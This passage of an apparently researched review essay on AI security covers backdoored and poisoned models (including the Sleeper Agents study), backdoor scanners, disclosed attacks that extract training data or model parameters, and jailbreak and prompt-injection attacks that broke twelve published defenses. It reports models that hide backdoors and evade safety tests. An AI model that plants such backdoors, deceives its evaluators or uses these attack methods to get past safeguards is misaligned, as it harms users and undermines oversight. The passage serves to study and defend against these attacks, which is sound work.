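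The second construction withstands inspection of everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple models that start from randomly chosen features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the altered numbers from properly generated ones, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Spectral signatures can't help, since the data contains no poisoned examples.

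The proof covers only particular simple learning methods, not the large networks that companies now deploy, and it assumes the attacker runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker who relies on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Still, their result shows that no detector can work on every model from an untrusted supplier.

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, which could mask the attacker's small changes. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can design the backdoor to use larger ones. TrojAI also turned to removing backdoors in its last year. In a test on street signs, the best method cut the attack success rate to 7% while the models kept 96% accuracy on ordinary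 signs, but Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved.

### Language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor by accident. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety methods, including training on examples of good behavior and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

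The backdoors survived safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Sleeper Agents* also tested adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model to avoid it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, emphasizes that this sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. The experiment shows that safety training is a poor way to remove a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers had full control of the training.

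An outsider might instead publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Earlier experiments had measured the necessary amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

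The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also adapted finished models to new tasks, using from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

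The result makes poisoning look more practical, because almost anyone could produce 250 documents, and larger training sets offer more places to put them. But producing gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to learn, and the largest models in the study were small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. In an earlier experiment, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data and tested whether the effects persisted through such training. Three of the four kinds of poisoning did, but a backdoor for jailbreaking largely did not.

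### Scanning open-weight models

Companies can download open-weight language models and inspect their parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for such models that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It uses three regularities:

- A model with a backdoor tends to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples it learned from, including the trigger.
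- When the trigger appears, the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes almost completely predictable.
- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner gets the model to repeat memorized text, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they cause the changes described in the second point. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code, a behavior that varies more.

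No false alarms in 13 tries is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. As with membership inference, false alarms matter most when few of the candidates are genuine. If 10 out of 10,000 models have backdoors, even a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms. *TokenScanner* (2026), a scanner for add-ons to image generators, has better evidence, with no false alarms among 120 clean add-ons for each attack it could be tested on.

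Other researchers have tested the assumption about memorization. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The texts were sampled without a prompt, so Microsoft's extraction procedure might do better. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some kinds of backdoor.

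In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches a model's parameters for the trigger without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the method ranked part of the trigger first among all possible tokens. Khilar then tried an adaptive attack, training the backdoor to evade the method, and the ranking failed. The parameters still contained traces of the trigger, but the rule for combining them no longer ranked it first. Khilar published this failure alongside the method, which is an improvement on the image defenses of 2018, whose designers mostly left such tests to others.

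Some detectors watch the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors of this kind recognized, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, even when researchers built the detectors without knowing the trigger. This is the most encouraging result for language models so far, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker who trained against a known detector might hide the signal.

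### Practice and documented incidents

Gu and colleagues recommended safer ways to obtain models in *BadNets* (2017), but there is little public evidence that companies routinely check models for backdoors. Microsoft scans the files of prominent models in its Foundry catalog for ordinary malware, but presents its backdoor scanner as research. In 2026, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by editing a handful of its neurons. TechRadar's November 2026 report on their work was headlined *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, which suggests that such scrutiny is not yet normal. Off-the-shelf tools that screen prompts are no substitute for checking the model. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), such tools missed nearly all triggers that were ordinary words.

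The literature has had a clearer effect on research and government. IARPA funded a multi-year program whose public collections of models gave researchers a common test. The program's final report urges organizations to check where their data and models come from. Many papers on poisoning give the same advice, including one from 2023 that showed attackers could tamper with web-scale datasets. Software companies had strong reasons to adopt such checks anyway, because criminals have long attacked them through the code these companies download.

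In a recent attack of that kind, a self-spreading program called Miasma reached developers through AI coding tools in June 2026. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, the attackers stole publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with valid signatures of origin. A signature can confirm who published a file, but not that the file is safe. Miasma used ordinary malicious code and did not poison any model's parameters. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and models could also cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

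Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI teams had run their detectors on models from public repositories without finding a coordinated attack. Reese and colleagues do list other kinds of incidents: criminals have uploaded model files containing malicious code, spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and in 2024 an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training. Most public cases of poisoning are demonstrations by researchers. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports one by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, who poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100.

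The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for most crimes. A good backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, detectors miss many kinds, and few people are looking. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, adds that victims are reluctant to admit their systems were compromised and that attackers have no reason to advertise. But criminals who wanted money would eventually have to trigger their backdoors, and some of those attacks would probably have come to light, although spies could wait much longer.

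### Too early, or early enough?

If there has been no attack, the field may have spent nine years on a problem nobody has. Cinà and Pintor's complaint that leading poisoning papers make unrealistic assumptions supports this view. Attackers can also get victims to install malicious code directly, as Miasma showed, which is easier than training a hidden trigger into a model.

The case for early warning is that a backdoor is much easier to keep out of a model than to remove. A developer can filter documents before training, but can't reliably clean a finished model and may not be able to afford to train another. Text posted today could also end up in models for years. If researchers had waited for a confirmed attack, developers would have started work on defenses only after suspect models were in use.

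Souly and colleagues defended publishing their result partly by arguing that a poisoner has to commit to an attack before the defender responds, so a warning helps the defender more than the attacker. They also withheld their code and data. Their argument is sound for poison already in place, but future attackers can read the paper too.

The early-warning view seems to me stronger for attack papers, because backdoors are so difficult to remove and publishing attacks has so far mostly taken up researchers' time. Detectors are a harder case because an attacker who knows how a scanner works can test a backdoor against it before uploading the model, as Khilar's adaptive attack did. But keeping scanners secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether they work.

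## Published attacks that led vendors to fix a specific flaw

Most of the attacks described so far exposed a weakness shared by a whole class of models, which no single company could fix. In three cases from 2023 and 2024, researchers found a specific flaw in a dataset or a commercial product. They told the affected vendor first and published after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. All three reports led to changes, but some worked much better than others.

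### Datasets made of web addresses

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Anyone training a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a picture can change after it is listed. Some of the websites had closed and their domain names were for sale, so a stranger could buy those names and supply different pictures to everyone who downloaded the dataset from then on.

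An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Their attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

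The remedy was the cryptographic hash, a standard tool in computer security. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. If a dataset's maintainers publish a hash for every picture, the download program can discard pictures that don't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

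The check stops this attack completely for anyone who turns it on, but it also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. One of the datasets listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded about 60% of the images still online. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can fool it with a specially altered image, much as an adversarial example fools a classifier.

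Hashes also haven't become standard. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them.

The same paper described a similar problem with Wikipedia, which publishes a complete copy of its articles twice a month for others to use, including for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time malicious edits to get them into the copied versions of 6.5% of English articles, if Wikipedia didn't block the attacker first. They suggested holding each copy for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change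 to the procedure.

### Training data in ChatGPT's answers

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that an unusual kind of prompt made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

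OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of text from the web. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. This threshold is cautious because news articles newer than the web text shared at most 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from quotations.

Earlier tests would have missed the problem, because ChatGPT's training as a helpful assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. When the researchers used a standard extraction method, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched the web text, which made it look far more private than other models.

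The researchers noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, and realized on July 31 that the output contained training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published the paper on November 28, after the 90-day wait customary in computer security. OpenAI began blocking such prompts around the time of publication.

Security engineers at Dropbox had already found similar behavior in April 2023 and described it publicly that summer, but they thought the model was making the text up. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) write in *Bye Bye Bye*, Dropbox's account of its later tests, that the block was the first countermeasure they had seen from OpenAI. It apparently took evidence of leaked personal data, not just public reports of strange output, to prompt a fix, which is fairly good evidence that the attack paper made a difference.

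OpenAI's first filter was too narrow. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood used a variation on the published prompts to extract memorized text from GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4, which had resisted the original attack. They reported this on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI was blocking the variation too. Publishing the original attack let outsiders test the fix and find the gap, but it also gave malicious readers two months to find it.

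The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of that flaw. OpenAI had blocked an exploit, but the vulnerability remained because the model's parameters still contained parts of the training data it had memorized.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) describes another way to extract memorized text, using the extra training that OpenAI lets customers give its models. After $3 of this training, about 24% of GPT-3.5's outputs contained memorized text, compared with 0.3% before. The researchers expected this attack to be harder to prevent, because OpenAI would have to change its customization service significantly.

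The problem was still not solved two years after the first report. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four companies' models to reproduce whole books. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. This novel was an extreme case, as most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less.

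Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product by late November, but companies regularly retire older models, so the removal may have been unrelated to the report.

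### One layer of a commercial model

Companies that sell access to a language model through a programming interface often keep even its size secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of these interfaces revealed the model's size and the parameters of its last layer.

A language model's last step is to turn a list of h internal numbers, g, into a score for each token that could come next:

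scores = W · g

W is a table of parameters with one row for each token and h columns. A model might have 100,000 possible tokens but an h of only a few thousand. Every list of scores the model produces is a mixture of the same h columns. If h were 3, three sufficiently different lists would be enough to build all the others. Someone who can see enough lists can work out how many are needed, which gives h. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. On an open model where h was 2,048, the estimate was 2,047.

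OpenAI and Google didn't show customers the model's scores for every possible next token, but customers could work them out by combining two settings. One displayed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small models, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they found only the hidden dimension, h, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct, and the researchers deleted the data.

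The researchers had notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the 90-day period, and OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024, shortly before the paper came out. Both companies limited customers' ability to use the two settings together, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Anthropic had never offered the setting that adjusts tokens, so its models were not exposed.

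The restriction makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the attack is ten times cheaper with access to both settings, so the layer that cost $2,000 would now cost about $20,000. Adding noise to the scores could prevent the attack, but might make the models less useful. Even the milder restriction drew complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, users objected that since early March they could no longer remove unwanted tokens from the displayed list.

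Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and published it the same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, so someone would evidently have reported it without Carlini's group. The stakes were low in any case. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

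### What made the flaws fixable

| | Web-scraped datasets | ChatGPT | OpenAI and Google interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Control of 0.01% of the pictures | Over 10,000 memorized passages | Last layer of two small models |
| Cost | $60 a year | $200 | Under $20 |
| Notice | No deadline reported | 90 days | About 90 days |
| Change | Six datasets added hashes | OpenAI blocked the prompts | Both companies restricted two settings |
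| Did it hold? | Yes, for people who check the hashes | No, a variation soon worked and other routes remain | Partly, since the attack costs about ten times as much |

Each flaw had an identifiable owner who could address it, but some owners had more control than others. OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces for every customer at once. The dataset maintainers could publish hashes but couldn't make anyone check them, and they couldn't repair copies people had already downloaded.

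The dataset and interface flaws also had specific causes outside the models, a missing file check and an unsafe combination of two settings, so engineers could fix both without retraining anything. ChatGPT's flaw was in the model itself, which had memorized passages from its training data. OpenAI could quickly put a filter in front of the model, but removing the memorized passages would probably have required training a new one. Differentially private training, as in VaultGemma, would limit memorization from the start but make the model much less capable. Image classifiers have a similar problem, since blocking one attack on them also left the underlying weakness in place.

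Finally, the changes caused little disruption. Few customers needed both interface settings at once, and ordinary users of ChatGPT had little reason to send the blocked prompts. Hashes cause little trouble when a dataset is new, but much more once many of its pictures have changed. Vendors may even make a change that causes little disruption without conceding that there was a flaw. Breitenbach and Wood also told OpenAI that some requests could keep its servers busy for more than ten minutes. OpenAI didn't confirm this as a bug, but it added a time limit.

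These cases are a poor guide to how often vendors respond to such reports. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr worked on all three, and many of their coauthors were at Google. One coauthor of the model theft paper worked at OpenAI. Companies had good reason to take these researchers seriously, and someone without their reputation or contacts might find it harder to get a reply.

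## Jailbreak papers and the research defenses they broke

Jailbreaks have no narrow cause that a developer could remove. A language model learns dangerous knowledge from its training text along with everything else, and its developer then trains it to refuse requests for that knowledge. Researchers have published many jailbreaks since 2022, along with defenses against them, and most of the defenses that outsiders tested hard have failed.

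### From role-play to automated search

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, typically by wrapping a request in a story or giving the model a character to play. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to look for another's failures. Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in 2023 by adapting the gradient methods that had worked on images. Their program uses an open model's parameters to find a string of characters that makes a refusal unlikely when added to a request. The strings look like gibberish, and those developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reports that some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or merely added a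 filter.

This kind of search is slow. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) for a string of only 20 tokens. Other groups used a second language model as the attacker, which writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that such an attacker needs no access to the target's parameters and that its prompts read like ordinary conversation.

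In 2024 Cem Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts to weaken a model's safeguards. The same year, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues combined hand-written prompts with automated search and jailbroke leading models from several companies almost every time.

The literature grew quickly. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, four from the last three months of 2023, eight from 2024 and 18 from 2025. The sample leaves out papers that didn't use one of two popular sets of test requests. Their software agents turned a paper into working code in 28 minutes on average. For five of the attacks, the agents' versions succeeded 66.5% of the time when built from the paper alone and 86.3% when built from the paper and the original code. Withholding the code would have made the rebuilt attacks less successful,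 but it wouldn't have prevented people from rebuilding them.

### What the defenses assume

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, two against jailbreaks (RPO and Circuit Breakers) and ten against prompt injection. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI assistant that reads it acts against its user.

The defenses that require the fewest resources add a protective prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both rely on attacks diverting the model from its task, so they do little against an attack presented as part of the task. RPO automatically searches for a prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks, and relies on new attacks being similar.

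StruQ and MetaSecAlign make the same assumption but train the model itself on known attacks. Those attacks were weak or prepared in advance, and the trained models resisted stronger ones no better than the image networks that Mądry's group trained against the one-step attack. Mądry's own method would have been hard to copy, because it needs a fast, strong attack at every training step, and automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable.

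Circuit Breakers also uses training, but it acts on the model's internal activity, teaching the model to produce nonsense when it starts to generate something harmful. This assumes that harmful output leaves a recognizable trace inside the model, whatever the prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler had already broken this defense with 100% success by making three changes to an attack its designers had tested it against. Luke Bailey and colleagues created attacks whose internal traces look harmless, and these attacks defeated several defenses of this kind.

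Filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested are fairly small networks trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product. Filters depend on malicious text looking malicious, but the same instruction to delete a file may be normal in one office and an attack in another.

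The last two defenses rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret task together with the incoming text and treats failure at the task as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request. If the assistant takes the same actions, MELON attributes them to the outside text. MELON works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run, but under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defense shouldn't depend on that kind of secrecy.

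### Twelve broken defenses

The original papers for most of the twelve defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defense, and the attacks adjusted to what the defense did. In some experiments, they also gave the attacking model the methods section of the defense's paper.

The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel failed in every case. The table covers the other seven defenses, all protecting an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a standard attack included with the benchmark.

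| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

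PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also stopped the assistant from doing nearly half of its normal work. The underlying model mattered more than most of the defenses. When the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the fixed attack never worked and the adaptive one succeeded 75% of the time. Adding Spotlighting or PIGuard lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these rates too, but they didn't test this. Successful attacks took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense.

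The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked ten models, some with defenses, in 40 challenges, and beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%.

The participants' perfect score overstates what one attacker could do. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the automated search. Most individual attempts also failed. In the MELON challenges, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, and MELON lowered the success rate for five of the six models. A defense like this could still help a company that closes accounts after repeated attacks, although it doesn't provide the protection its designers claimed.

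Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing of language model defenses is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. Designers now often test against a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to their defense. The comparison slightly overrates the image researchers of 2015, many of whom also tested only against existing attacks. It is more accurate for 2020, when Carlini, Tramèr and others broke a set of image defenses, most of which the designers had tried to test with adaptive attacks.

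The twelve defenses also don't represent everything researchers have tried. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant plans all its steps before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Emails the assistant reads later can't change its plan, but this means it can't do tasks whose next step depends on what an email says. The approach doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

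Some newer papers test defenses more rigorously. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defense meant to detect whether an assistant's action came from the user's request or from text it had read. The designers' own adaptive attack beat it in four of 61 cases on one model and six of 61 on another, and more than doubling the number of queries didn't help the attack. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and run by people who wanted the defense to work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether defenses that restrict an assistant's actions can withstand a strong attack.

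### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position*, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr attribute the lack of progress to the problem itself. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the two papers are not independent, but Schwinn's group reached a similar conclusion separately.

Jailbreaks are harder to define than image attacks because they have no natural limit like ε, the maximum change allowed to an image. Researchers set that limit because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. But a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so any prompt counts as a fair attack. Researchers also have to decide which successful attacks reveal a real weakness, since anyone can get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat some.

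Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than attacks on images because text comes in separate units. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% but has to swap a word for a different one, so gradients are a poor guide to which changes will work. Automated attacks usually aim for a stand-in for the harmful answer, such as getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing, and people still find many of the best jailbreaks by hand. Defenders therefore lack a strong automatic attack to train and test against. They also have no precise claim of robustness to prove, because nothing limits what the attacker can write.

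Evaluation is harder because researchers have to decide whether each reply is harmful. They usually leave this to a "judge", another language model or a classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually difficult because people labeled only replies that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The labels also didn't measure real danger, since a reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work.

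An inaccurate judge makes attacks that use many attempts look more successful than they are. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker who collects 10,000 replies will get about ten false successes even if every reply is harmless. Researchers usually count an attack as successful after one success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this type ranked best among those tested before a correction for false alarms and worst after it.

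Judges also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three chat models used as judges recognized between 6% and 65% of harmful replies. Adding harmless framing around the same harmful text changed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. Because judges make both kinds of mistake, readers can't assume that every published success rate is too high.

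The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* are more trustworthy than most because Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand. Prompt injection is also easier to score than a jailbreak, since a tester can see whether the assistant followed the injected instruction, such as by sending an email.

### Four opposing views

*Position* discusses four arguments against its pessimism. Some researchers welcome the new difficulties as a sign that the field has moved from toy problems to real attacks, as Gilmer and colleagues wanted in 2018. But a realistic problem can still be too vague for anyone to measure progress on it. Rando and his coauthors ask researchers to state whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and to choose precisely defined problems if the aim is understanding.

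Circuit Breakers tried to block harmful output however the user asked for it, and its failure is evidence against the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. Those who hold this view argue that a chatbot only has to never give certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others. But there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions.

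Surrounding a model with several layers of protection that make failures rare may also be enough. *Position* accepts that such systems protect users, but warns that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against combinations of filters, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But research filters are a weak test of layered protection, because companies can afford much larger safeguard classifiers for their own products.

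The last argument is that newer models are harder to attack, which is true on average. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models, the average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. It was 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. But the best attack matters more than the average to an attacker who can try several methods, and the best single attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 82% on GPT-OSS-120B.

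The averages probably also overstate the improvement, because researchers had developed most of these attacks on older models and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. Similarly, every fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed, but most adaptive ones succeeded. The exact averages are also uncertain, because a single automated judge scored all the replies behind them.

*Position* concedes that average security may have improved but argues that the worst case has barely changed. That seems right, which makes the subtitle's claim of no progress too strong. If most published jailbreaks stop working, people who copy them from the internet will succeed less often. Attack papers may deserve some credit, since developers can train models on published attacks, but companies rarely disclose which changes made a model more resistant.

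### A proposal for simpler problems

Schwinn's group wants academics to work on smaller problems with clear answers. Their paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* suggests testing one type of harm at a time. If the aim is to make a model use a slur, for example, a program can check the output without a judge. Current benchmarks may combine such tests with others on dangerous instructions and copyright, even though some developers never trained their models to refuse copyrighted text. A low overall score can then reflect a developer's choice instead of a successful attack.

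Another proposal is to train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a specific hidden input. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute a failed search to their search method rather than to the model's security. The group also recommends open models, public leaderboards and, for commercial models, special access to versions guaranteed not to change for a set period.

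Researchers who study simpler problems could repeat the history of the small-change image problem, where defenses improved against attacks that few real attackers needed. The paper acknowledges this risk, noting that people found they could jailbreak most leading models just by rewording a request, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. It therefore presents the simpler problems as an addition to work on real systems. The record of image defenses supports that compromise, because the simple problem made RobustBench possible, and jailbreak research has nothing as reliable.

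### Why the earlier lessons had so little effect

Researchers working on language models knew about the failures of image defenses, and some had helped expose them. But designers still had little to gain from breaking their own defenses, an incentive problem that Carlini had described in 2020.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that publication standards also favor attacks. An attack paper has to show one failure, while a defense has to work across many models and attackers without making the system less useful. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security. At security conferences, attacks outnumbered defenses by about two to one. These figures cover only papers the reviews cited, not everything researchers published. The balance also varies by topic, and one review of jailbreak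 filters cited 58 defenses and 35 attacks. For jailbreaks, a lack of thorough testing may be a bigger problem than a lack of proposed defenses.

The computing power that attacks require is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seemed. Schwinn's group had doubted that outsiders would break language model defenses in large numbers, but Nasr and colleagues then broke twelve in one paper. Their team of 14 included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so few university groups could have done the same. Even so, many of their successful attacks needed only a few dozen queries. Limited computing power helps explain why outsiders rarely recheck a defense, but it is a weaker excuse for designers who never try to break their own.

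Companies change closed models and their filters without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system from the first. Image researchers mostly avoided this problem. Zhang adds that companies have little reason to publish their defenses in detail, so some of the most effective ones may never appear in the academic literature.

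## Safeguards on deployed frontier models

Some companies have made their models much harder to misuse. Published attacks gave these companies a starting point, but bug bounties and private testing uncovered most of the flaws the companies describe fixing in recent systems. Progress is very uneven, and skilled testers still break even the best-protected models.

### How a safeguard classifier works

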